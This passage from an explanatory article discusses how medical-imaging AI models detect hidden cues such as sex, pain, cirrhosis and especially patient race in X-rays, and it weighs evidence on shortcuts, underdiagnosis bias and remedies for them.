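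Dieck and colleagues covered parts of each image in turn and found that the area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, mattered most. They noticed that the angles between the main blood vessels there differed between the sexes. Yamashita and colleagues had identified the same feature from anatomy. Earlier scans had suggested that women's eyes are shaped slightly more like a rugby ball, which brings the upper and lower vessels closer together. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a combination of such measurements, including the shape of the disc and the color around it, identified the sex of young adults with an AUC of 0.779. Eye length may be part of the explanation. In a Japanese island population, *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* found that men and women whose retinas had more typically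 male measurements tended to have longer eyes.

Yamashita and colleagues had tested about 40 measurements on one dataset. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of 40 useless measurements would look significant by chance. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), guarded against this by using separate images for each stage:

1. They trained a network on 4,746 images of healthy eyes, studied visualizations of what it responded to and wrote down 14 specific hypotheses.
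2. They tested all 14 on 100 new images, and nine held up.
3. They tested those nine on another 400 images, and five held up.

Men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and branching points, the vessels covered more of one quadrant, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The team taught these differences to 26 eye doctors and 31 other people. Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* reports that both groups' accuracy rose from about 50% to 66% after the training. Dieck and colleagues had less success teaching vessel angles through an online quiz, where people averaged 54%.

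These findings show that the sexes differ in the retina itself, but they don't fully explain the networks' success. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) gives the size of the vessel differences as 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations. If a measurement follows a bell curve with equal spread in both sexes, a difference of $d$ standard deviations corresponds to

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

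where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The largest of the differences in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* gives an AUC of about 0.58. Reaching 0.97 would take a difference of about 2.66, or nearly 80 unrelated differences of 0.30 combined. Much of the cue therefore remains unnamed.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) tested their model on outside images in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. It identified sex correctly for 85.4% of healthy eyes, but for 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Korot and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the model relies on the fovea. The drop also supports an anatomical origin for the cue, because a camera artifact would not obviously depend on the health of the fovea.

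The evidence for blood pressure is less complete. High blood pressure changes the vessels of the retina, so the prediction is plausible, and the network explained 36% of the variation. But Poplin and colleagues could test the prediction in only one data source, and the network's estimates leveled off above about 150 mmHg, where accuracy matters most. Blood pressure also rises with age, so if a network can estimate age from the image, that estimate gives it some information about blood pressure.

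The same doubt applies to the result that sounds most useful. A network given only the image predicted heart attacks, strokes and similar events within five years with an AUC of 0.70, based on 150 events. The patient's age alone gave an AUC of 0.66, and the margins of error overlapped. The network might have been largely estimating the patient's age, which the doctor already knows.

### Pain that the standard grade misses

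The X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which appeared to reveal beer drinking, also led to one of the best-known discoveries of this kind. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside the knee that the standard grading scale, which dates from the 1950s, misses.

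Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a network to predict the pain patients reported instead of the grade radiologists gave. A network trained to copy the grades would have learned to ignore whatever radiologists ignore. The standard grade accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black and white patients, while the network's score accounted for 43%. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. Networks trained on more diverse patients reduced the gaps more.

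Pierson and colleagues conclude that much of the unexplained pain comes from the knee. The improvement over the radiologists' grade is good evidence that the X-rays contain more information about pain than doctors had used, but weaker evidence about where that information comes from. Networks can often recognize a patient's race from an X-ray, and a network that predicted more pain for Black patients, or that recognized clinics with many patients in pain, would also account for part of the racial gap. Comparing the two knees of the same person separates these explanations, because race, income and clinic are the same for both.

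Doctors use the severity of knee damage to help decide who gets a new joint, so a better measure could give underserved patients fairer access to surgery. But even if a score predicts pain, doctors would still need to know whether patients with high scores get relief from the operation.

### Cirrhosis through fluid, mutations through their companions

Sometimes the cue comes from a part of the patient's illness that accompanies the target condition. In *Development of the AI-Cirrhosis-ECG Score*, Ahn, Attia and colleagues (2022) trained a network to detect cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver, from an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity). They used records of 5,212 patients who had received liver transplants at the Mayo Clinic, and matched each patient by age and sex to four people without liver disease. The AUC was 0.908. The network's score was higher in patients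 with worse liver disease and fell after a transplant.

The fall after a liver transplant is the best evidence that the cue comes from the illness, because a transplant doesn't change a patient's sex, build or ethnicity. But advanced cirrhosis often fills the abdomen with fluid, which can weaken the electrical signal reaching the electrodes, and this fluid usually goes away after a transplant too. Cirrhosis also affects the heart's rhythm directly, and many patients take drugs that slow the heart. The fall is consistent with all of these explanations.

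Suppose that the network detected nothing but fluid, and that 70% of transplant candidates and 5% of the comparison group had it. For a yes-or-no cue, the AUC is the average of the share of sick patients flagged and the share of healthy people not flagged:

$$\frac{0.70 + 0.95}{2} \approx 0.83.$$

In patients with early cirrhosis, who have no fluid yet, the same network would do no better than guessing. Fluid is a legitimate signal for flagging advanced disease, although heart failure and some cancers also cause it. In a program meant to find cirrhosis early, fluid would be a shortcut. Testing the network on patients with early cirrhosis and no fluid could change this verdict.

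Tissue slides raise a similar problem. Many teams have trained networks to predict a tumor's mutations from microscope images, hoping to save the time and cost of genetic tests. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* describes a well-known model that predicted lung cancer mutations this way. Later analyses suggested that the model may have used confounders, or that some samples appeared in both the training and the test data. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks can recognize which hospital prepared a slide, and that accuracy for some tumor features drops when each hospital's slides are kept entirely in either the training or the test set.

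Separating the hospitals does not help if two mutations tend to occur in the same tumors everywhere. Dawood, Branson and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is common, so that a network trained to predict one molecular feature often responds to the visible effects of another. In colon cancer, for example, tumors with a faulty DNA repair system often attract many immune cells, which a network can see, and they are more likely than others to have a mutation in a gene called BRAF. Take 1,000 invented patients:

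| Tumors | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty DNA repair | 50 | 50 |
| Working DNA repair | 50 | 850 |

A network that recognizes only faulty repair flags half of the patients with the mutation and clears 94% of the rest, for an AUC of 0.72. Within either row of the table, its AUC is 0.50, because it detects nothing about BRAF. The result would probably hold at other hospitals, since the two features occur together there too. A laboratory could reasonably use the network to decide which samples to test first. A doctor who used it to prescribe a drug against the BRAF mutation would choose wrongly for half of the flagged patients and miss half of those who need the drug. Reporting accuracy separately for each row would reveal the problem.

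### How much proof is enough

Hill and colleagues argue that claiming a discovery from a pattern a network finds in medical images "demands far greater proof than simply showing a model found correlations". This is reasonable because almost any label will correlate with something in a large archive, and a network can find that correlation without anyone noticing. The work on predicting sex from retinal images is a fair example of the proof needed. Independent teams repeated the prediction, measured specific differences and confirmed them on new images.

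Other researchers think doctors can use a prediction without knowing what it depends on. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, because they could see that it did. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam wrote in 2021 that the available methods for explaining individual predictions are too unreliable to reassure doctors or patients, and recommended thorough validation instead. But DeGrave and colleagues call explanation a prerequisite for clinical use, because a model that relies on a shortcut found in every hospital will pass validation.

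This dispute arises partly because people are making different claims. Anyone who claims that men's and women's retinas differ needs evidence that the cue comes from the body. But a model can be shown to help patients without explaining the cue, if patients do better when doctors use it. Trials of aspirin compared people who took it with people who did not, so holding a model to the same standard requires a trial in which some doctors use it and others don't. A high AUC on stored images, even from many hospitals, is much weaker evidence that the model helps patients. Zech and colleagues similarly call for prospective tests in real use, because a model that relies on common medical habits may generalize well and still be of little use.

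How much of a model's behavior needs explaining also depends on how doctors use its output. Badgeley and colleagues write that a fully autonomous model can benefit from patient and process information, and that it is "inconsequential whether this behavior is explicitly known". But a doctor advised by a model will combine its score with facts that may already have influenced it. Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture and a recent fall triples the odds, so that a patient who has fallen has a risk of about 8.5%. If the model's score has risen only because the X-ray reveals the fall, and the doctor then allows for the fall again, the odds go up ninefold and the estimated risk becomes about 22%.

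Badgeley and colleagues simulated this situation by combining the image model's score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss was small on average, but a doctor cannot tell which patients it affects. A retinal model of heart risk has the same weakness if it mostly estimates age, so the useful test is how much it improves a risk calculation that already includes the patient's age.

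## Race in medical images

Race is a harder cue to judge than age or sex. Networks can predict a patient's race from X-rays in which radiologists see no sign of it, and nobody has fully explained how. Researchers disagree about whether diagnostic models rely on race and what to do if so.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They define race as a social, political and legal category, and note that people differ more genetically within races than between them. They mainly used three large collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. When they tested each network on the other two collections, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the group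 and the collection. Networks also recognized race in chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (AUC 0.81).

Radiologists can't reliably identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists with more than ten years' experience tried to do so for 480 X-rays and did only marginally better than guessing.

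Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations in two ways. They tried to predict race from the suspected factor alone, where a low AUC means the factor explains little. They also tried to predict race from images without the factor, where a high AUC means the factor isn't necessary.

| Suspected factor | What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
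| Breast tissue | Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease | Diagnostic labels alone | At most 0.61 |
| Disease | Only X-rays with no finding | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Bone density | X-rays without their brightest areas | About 0.95 |
| Several combined | Age, sex, disease and body build | 0.65 |

The researchers then degraded the images. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, and the networks still did better than chance at 4 by 4. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. One filter removed the broad shapes and kept only fine detail, until the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were looking at an X-ray. The networks still recognized race well in these images. In most cases, they also did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole.

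### Anatomy, illness or the way hospitals take the image

These results rule out some simple explanations but leave three broad ones. The groups' bodies may differ slightly in many places, much as men's and women's retinas do. The groups may differ in illness and in the care they have received. Or hospitals may take the groups' X-rays differently.

The models' accuracy at other hospitals suggests that the cue is in the patient, since a quirk of one hospital's equipment should not carry over to another. Models could also still predict race when Gichoya and colleagues used data from a single machine or a single hospital location. But no one has identified an anatomical feature that explains the predictions. Doctors would have suggested body mass index, breast density and bone density first, and none of them explains much. The test for bone was also imperfect, because clipping the brightest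 pixels may leave some bone visible.

Illness is harder to rule out as an explanation than the table suggests. A diagnostic label indicates whether a patient has fluid around the lungs, for example, but not how much, how long it has been there or how doctors have treated it. Networks could use such differences to predict race even if the labels don't reveal it. After training on Boston X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases, a network predicted race with an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing the data may have removed useful information about illness or just left the network with fewer images to learn from.

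The acquisition account concerns imaging settings such as the view, the direction in which the beam passes through the body. Technicians usually X-ray a standing patient from back to front and a bedridden one from front to back. If one racial group more often arrives too sick to stand, the view gives some information about race. Gichoya and colleagues had reasoned that hospitals in Boston and Stanford imaged everyone by the same process, "presumably independently of race". In 2024 Lotter challenged that assumption in a paper on how acquisition settings influence the recognition of race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe Lotter's results as showing that settings such as the view are major contributors to that recognition. Lotter also reported that correcting for these factors reduced underdiagnosis bias,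 the tendency of models to declare sick patients healthy more often in some groups than in others.

That second result matters more for patients than the first. It suggests that part of the harm comes from technical differences that developers can correct without settling what race is or how a network detects it. But a single setting can't explain the accuracy of race prediction. Suppose that 60% of one group's X-rays and 40% of another's came from bedside machines. A network that recognized only the view would have an AUC of

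$$\frac{0.60 + 0.60}{2} = 0.60,$$

far below 0.97. Acquisition could account for the rest only if many such settings differed between the groups, and differed in similar ways at several hospitals.

Sutariya and Petersen also mention a network that recognized race using only a count of how often each shade of gray occurs in an X-ray. The count contains no shapes, so the result rules out any explanation that requires a particular organ or bone. It doesn't distinguish between the remaining explanations, because body build, illness and exposure settings all change how bright an image is.

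The answer may also differ between types of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, researchers trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize. The experiments suggested that the networks predicted race from confounders, such as characteristics that are more common in one group of patients. That is plausible because standard ultrasound measurements hardly differ between races, which suggests that the heart itself carries little information about race. *An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* found information about race in hand-designed features of breast MRI scans, again with several possible confounders.

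### Do disease models rely on race?

In 2021 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that networks more often wrongly classified patients from underserved groups, including Black patients, as healthy. Networks can also recognize race, but this does not establish that recognizing race causes the errors. Gichoya and colleagues encouraged that causal conclusion in an early version of their study. They showed that the internal state of disease networks revealed race, and inferred that such networks were likely to "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

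Glocker, Jones and colleagues tested that inference in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021; final journal version 2023). They trained probes to predict race from the internal states of several networks, using Stanford X-rays.

| What the network had learned beforehand | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
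| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race could be predicted equally well from the internal state of a network trained only on everyday photographs and from that of a network trained to detect disease. The first network can't have learned to use race in diagnosis, so the presence of race information in the disease network is almost no evidence here that it relies on race.

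Glocker and colleagues also examined error rates, setting each network's threshold so that 20% of all patients with some finding would wrongly get the result "no finding". Among Black patients, the rate was about 23% in the Stanford data and 25% in the Boston data. But the groups also differed in other ways, including age. Black patients in the Stanford data were five to eight years younger on average. When the researchers drew new test sets that matched the groups for age and rates of disease, the gaps for "no finding" shrank in Boston and disappeared in Stanford.

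The gap for pleural effusion remained even in the matched test sets, where the networks found a smaller share of the effusions in Black patients. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* puts the shortfall in the group's work on Stanford X-rays at 10.7% to 11.6% relative to the average, on a measure that combines detection and false alarms. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks used race, though they caution that their methods could miss a weak effect. They suggest incorrect labels as another possible cause, because matching patients does not correct a doctor's wrong diagnosis.

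In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) conclude that networks trained to read chest X-rays use demographic shortcuts. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, using different methods and settings, and compared how strongly each network encoded a patient's demographic group with how unequally it performed across groups. The correlation between the two was 0.71 for effusion with patients grouped by race, and 0.82 for "no finding" with patients grouped by age.

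The approach resembles shortcut testing with age, so it provides stronger evidence than a single probe. But a training method that changes how much a network encodes race may change much else about the network. The correlation would also arise if some methods produced networks that were worse at recognizing disease in the smaller group.

A more direct test is to take the information out and see what happens to the diagnosis. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with 230,697 X-rays from Boston and six networks that had learned from other images. Let $X$ be a network's internal state and $\hat X(a)$ the part of it that a linear model can predict from an attribute $a$, such as race. They subtracted this part, retrained a simple classifier on what was left and measured

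$$\text{dependence on } a = \text{AUC}(X) - \text{AUC}\big(X - \hat X(a)\big).$$

| Attribute | AUC for reading it from the internal state | Average loss of diagnostic AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Although the networks encoded race clearly, the classifiers barely depended on it. They depended twelve times as much on signs of heart failure, which the networks encoded less clearly. The classifiers depended more on attributes that were more strongly associated with the finding in the hospital's records. The strength of this association alone explained about half of the variation in dependence.

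The racial gaps persisted. On average across the findings, the AUC was 0.071 higher for the best-served of four racial groups than for the worst-served. Removing race reduced the gap only to 0.070, and removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) increased it to 0.079. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the groups in the findings themselves and in how common they are. Some of the gap is noise, because four estimates would rarely be identical even if all four groups were equally well served.

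This is good evidence that race is not an important cue for simple classifiers of this kind. It doesn't show the same for the networks that Yang and colleagues trained end to end in 2024, which could use race in more complicated ways. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still recognize race with an AUC of 0.91. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes, but they had not tested this. The later evidence supports at most a modest effect.

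### What happened to debiased models at new hospitals

Developers can try to stop a network from relying on race. The study by Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with several remedies. Some gave more weight to underrepresented groups. Others used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal state, and the first is trained to make that prediction fail. On new X-rays from Boston, the best of these methods nearly closed the gaps while keeping the AUC about the same. In some tasks, however, the predicted probabilities became less reliable for some groups than for others.

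The improvement in fairness often did not carry over to other hospitals. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but in 5 of 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient attribute, the networks that were fairer in Boston were less fair on outside data. In three more, the relation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was only weakly positive. One reason is that moving a network to a new hospital can harm groups unequally. When a network trained in Stanford was used in Boston, the share of sick patients it classified as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, although it had treated both alike in Stanford.

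Developers usually have to choose a network before they see data from the next hospital, so Yang and colleagues looked for a selection rule that would give fairer results there. Choosing the network that encoded the demographic attribute least worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap on the Boston data. Adversarial training also gave the smallest gaps at new hospitals on average. These results are the strongest argument for removing demographic information, but they mostly concern age and sex. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so only 8 of the 42 comparisons involved race, all of them on Stanford images.

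Sutariya and Petersen tested simpler remedies that change the image before it enters the network. They trained disease-detection networks on X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from Stanford.

| Preparation of the X-ray | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis | Average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
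| Everything outside the lungs masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Local contrast enhanced | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Cropping made race harder to detect and narrowed the gap with almost no loss of performance, and Sutariya and Petersen recommend it. But the results in the other rows don't suggest that the encoding of race causes the gap. Masking removed the most information about race but left the gap unchanged, and enhancing the contrast narrowed the gap without removing any of that information. On other X-rays from Boston, cropping did not reduce the encoding of race, and the gap was slightly wider.

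### Where the criteria disagree

Race in an X-ray is clearly a shortcut by the test of human-likeness, since radiologists neither see it nor believe they need it. The test of stability gives a less obvious answer, because the link between the image and race holds across hospitals, but a disease model needs a stable link between race and disease. Glocker and colleagues' figures for pleural effusion show how much the link between race and disease can vary.

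| Collection | White patients with effusion | Black patients with effusion | Odds for Black patients relative to White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 41% | 33% | 0.71 |
| Boston | 27% | 16% | 0.51 |

Black patients had lower odds of a recorded effusion in both Boston and Stanford, but the difference was much larger in Boston. A network that had learned the size of the difference in Boston would underestimate the risk to Black patients in Stanford.

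The causal criterion also counts against treating race as a legitimate signal, though not decisively. Race does not cause fluid to collect around a lung in the way that heart failure does. It may affect illness indirectly, for example through income or access to care, and Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that such effects can vary by place and period. But a cue can help with diagnosis without being a cause, so it is more useful to ask whether race carries information about the disease that would remain valid where doctors use the model.

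The Boston figures show why this is difficult to answer. They may reflect a real difference, since patients in the two groups may come to the hospital at different ages and for different reasons. Now suppose instead that 27% of both groups had an effusion, but that doctors had missed four in ten of the effusions in Black patients. The records would then show a rate of

$$0.6 \times 27\% \approx 16\%,$$

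exactly as they do. Nobody has shown that doctors missed anything like this many, but the labels alone can't exclude it. In the first case, a network that uses race makes better predictions on average. In the second, it repeats the doctors' mistakes, and a test on the same records would reward it for doing so.

Whether race serves the intended use depends partly on which case is true. A hospital forecasting how many patients will need treatment could use a real difference in rates. But a doctor reading one X-ray wants to know whether this patient has fluid around the lungs. Lowering the estimate because the patient is Black may be accurate on average and still harm Black patients who do have fluid, because they would need more obvious signs than White patients before the model flagged it.

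### Remove it, audit it or replace it

Those who want to remove racial information argue that a network can't misuse information it doesn't have. They can point to the results with adversarial training and to newer methods such as *Stride-Net* (2026). *Stride-Net* masks some of the features a network uses and trains the network to make racial groups harder to tell apart from its internal state. On the Boston and Stanford collections, it made results fairer across racial groups while keeping or improving accuracy.

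Gichoya and colleagues doubt that racial information can be removed, because it is spread over the whole image and survives noise, blur and cropping. Kim and colleagues' results also cast doubt on whether removing it would help. Yang and colleagues warned in 2024 that forcing error rates to be equal can make a model worse for everyone, so the gap could close without helping Black patients. The strongest support for removal would be a trial at several new hospitals in which networks without racial information missed fewer diseases in Black patients and no more in anyone else. To show that the benefit came from removing racial information, the experimenters would also have to remove an equal amount of unrelated information from other networks and find no such benefit.

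Gichoya and colleagues prefer that developers audit performance separately by race, sex and age, and they recommend that image collections include patients' self-reported race so that others can do the same. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* likewise says that removing protected variables is not enough and recommends examining error rates and consequences in each group. An audit works whether or not anyone understands how the network recognizes race, and it would also detect performance gaps with other causes, such as a shortage of training images.

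An auditor still has to decide what equality means. Suppose that a network detects 80% of effusions and raises a false alarm for 20% of the other patients, in both groups. With the Boston rates, the chance that a patient with an alarm really has an effusion is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.27}{0.8 \times 0.27 + 0.2 \times 0.73} \approx 60\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.8 \times 0.16}{0.8 \times 0.16 + 0.2 \times 0.84} \approx 43\%$$

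for White and Black patients respectively. The error rates are equal, but the same alarm means different things. If the auditor demands instead that an alarm always mean the same risk, the error rates will differ. Glocker and colleagues mention research showing that a model may even need information about group membership to be fair, for instance to set a separate threshold for each group.

An audit's result also depends on its labels and on where it is done. If the doctors who labeled the images overlooked effusions in Black patients, a network that overlooks the same ones will pass. A network that passes in Boston may fail in Stanford, so Yang and colleagues call for continued monitoring of networks in use. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of those colleagues, advises hospitals to train models on their own patients if they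 have enough data. The case for auditing would be strongest if two conditions were met. Networks that kept racial information would have to match a more reliable diagnosis, such as one from a CT scan, at least as well in every group as networks without it. Hospitals would also have to be able to correct the gaps that audits revealed.

The remaining proposal is to replace race with whatever it stands for. An algorithm for allocating extra care shows how this can work. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used the cost of their care to measure how ill they were. After researchers corrected that measure, it identified considerably more Black patients for help. The study of knee pain in underserved patients similarly trained a network on patients' own reports instead of radiologists' grades. For chest X-rays,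 candidates include age, heart failure and the view. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that simple classifiers already depend far more on age and heart failure than on race.

The difficulty is that nobody has a complete list. Age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race with an AUC of only 0.65, so most of what networks recognize lies outside these variables. Matching patients by age and rates of disease also left the effusion gap in place. Replacement would succeed if, for some set of measured variables $V$, race $R$ added nothing to the prediction of the disease $Y$ from the image $X$:

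$$P(Y \mid X, V, R) = P(Y \mid X, V).$$

Researchers could check this at each hospital that records race, but they would need a measure of the disease that doesn't depend on the original reports. If doctors had missed effusions more often in Black patients, race would still help predict the doctors' reports after the researchers had accounted for every real difference between the patients.
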